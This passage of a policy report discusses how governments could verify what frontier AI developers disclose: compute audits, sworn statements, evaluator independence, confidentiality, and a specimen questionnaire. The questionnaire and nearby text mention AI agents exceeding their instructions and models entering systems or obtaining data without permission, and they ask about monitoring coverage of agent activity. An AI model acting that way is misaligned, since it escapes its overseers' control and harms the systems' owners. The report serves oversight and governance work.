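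An audit of records can find models the company did not report. A cluster that performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, with its chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed, can perform about 3.2 × 10²⁶ in a 92-day quarter. If the company's declared training, experiments and customer service add up to 2 × 10²⁶, the remaining 1.2 × 10²⁶ would be enough for an unreported frontier training run. But if the chips run at 35 per cent, the gap shrinks to about 0.8 × 10²⁶, which is too small for a run above the reporting threshold. Auditors would therefore need the cluster's logs, which they could compare with electricity bills and payments to cloud providers.

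A sworn statement is cheaper than an audit, and works best if one senior person must sign it. Anthropic has proposed that each company name an officer responsible for its safety framework and, separately, confirm before releasing a frontier model that it has implemented the framework. An officer who faces prosecution for a false answer has good reason to question the technical teams before signing, but the signature adds nothing if those teams have missed a problem.

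Officials can learn what a company's report left out by interviewing the people who tested the model. They might ask several engineers separately which test result surprised them most, then check whether those results appear in the company's answers. Managers should not attend, and staff need legal protection against retaliation. Officials can use the interviews to decide which records to request, but not to establish how capable a model is.

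Evaluators who work inside a company can notice changes that nobody thought to report. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to independent evaluators in September, and Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the government to make such promises enforceable. OpenAI has since introduced what Zvi, in *AI #195*, calls "somewhat embedded evaluators". METR's close access at Anthropic let it reach conclusions no outsider could have reached, but Anthropic controlled that access and redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the company's progress. An evaluator with a duty to the government could have given officials this analysis in confidence.

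Evaluators can also grow too close to a developer, especially if it pays them. The August blueprint would send developers' fees through a fund run by the regulator, limit how much of an evaluator's income could come from one developer, and rotate the staff. It also proposes a permanent team of government examiners, like the one the Federal Reserve uses to supervise the largest banks.

Agencies that buy a model can also check the developer's answers against their own logs. If a developer reports that its agents almost never exceed their instructions, but an agency's logs show them doing so once in every 200 tasks, officials should find out why. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a customised version of the model or unusually difficult work.

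All this takes staff and money. CAISI receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends at least $84 million. On its current budget, CAISI could probably repeat a few important tests but not examine every developer continuously.

### Who may see the answers?

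If one office stored every developer's training plans, security weaknesses and test results together, a spy who broke in once could steal them all. The office could keep each company's answers on a separate system with no outside connection, record who opens them and delete details it no longer needs. It should leave model weights on the developer's own secure computers whenever testers can work there.

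Most officials don't need the full answers. The agency that protects civilian networks needs to know which systems a new model can attack, and how soon, but not how the developer trained it. Ball and Frazier say this agency should handle model information as carefully as it handles software flaws that private researchers report, or companies will conclude that cooperation leads to leaks. The confidentiality rule in section 705 limits disclosure, but a new demand should also name the offices that may receive each answer.

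Officials who assess risk should be separate from those who buy models. If a buyer learned from a confidential filing that a company urgently needed revenue to pay for its next training run, the buyer could use this to push down the price. Companies would then disclose less. Buyers can still safely send their usage logs and incident records to assessors.

Separating assessment from offensive work is even more important. Suppose a developer reports that its next model can break into a widely used kind of router. Assessors would want the manufacturer to fix the flaw before the model's release, but an intelligence agency might want to keep using the flaw for spying. The NSA, whose director designates covered frontier models, has both interests because it helps defend American networks and breaks into foreign ones. An assessment office with its own staff and managers could warn the manufacturer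 without first asking the agency's hackers. In an emergency, a small group of senior officials could share information between the office and the hackers, provided they recorded their reasons.

Separation from political leaders is harder because they have to make the decisions. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more influence and money, and both could happen. As a safeguard, assessors could file a dated finding before they brief the White House, so that an inspector or a congressional committee could later check whether anyone had changed it.

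Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, objects to Amodei's plan for a legal speed limit. He complains that Amodei spends pages on making AI behave well and none on the officials who would have power over it. The same objection applies to information demands, so rules on who may read the answers should carry penalties for officials who break them.

### A specimen questionnaire

The questions below are examples written for this report, and no agency has issued them. A government would send them to developers already on its list, and a named officer at each company would swear to the answers.

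| | Question | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For which training runs above 10²⁵ operations have you reserved chips in the next six months, and when will each start? | When to book testers and computing power |
| 2 | On what date did each unreleased model first get permission to change your code or start training runs, and how many copies now run? | Whether to request a test before release |
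| 3 | What did each model score on cyber, biological and chemical tests at three levels of effort, with which tools and safeguards? | Whom to warn, and which tests to repeat |
| 4 | Which dangerous-capability tests did you plan but not finish, and why? | Which tests the government should run itself |
| 5 | How many people and automated accounts can copy the full weights, and how far did outside testers get when they last tried to steal them? | Security requirements, and help from counter-intelligence |
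| 6 | When has a model entered a system or obtained data without permission, including during tests, and when did you find out? | Whether to warn victims or ask for a pause in testing |
| 7 | What share of your agents' activity do you monitor, and what share of the alerts does a person read? | How far to trust a report of no incidents |
| 8 | How much computing power does your research use, what share goes to work AI does without approval at each step, and how much of that work do people review? | How often to require reports, and whether a new model should wait before doing research |
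| 9 | What have you learned that makes an earlier answer wrong or incomplete? | Whether to correct advice already given to other agencies |

The first question starts at 10²⁵ operations, a low level chosen so that the answers include runs slightly below 10²⁶. The government needs answers to the second and sixth questions within days of an event, and notice within days when any run on the first list starts. The other answers can wait for the quarterly report.

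A government should accept "we have not tested this" as an answer to the third question, without penalizing the company. Otherwise a company may run one quick, weak test to get a low score to report, and officials may take that score as evidence that the model is harmless.
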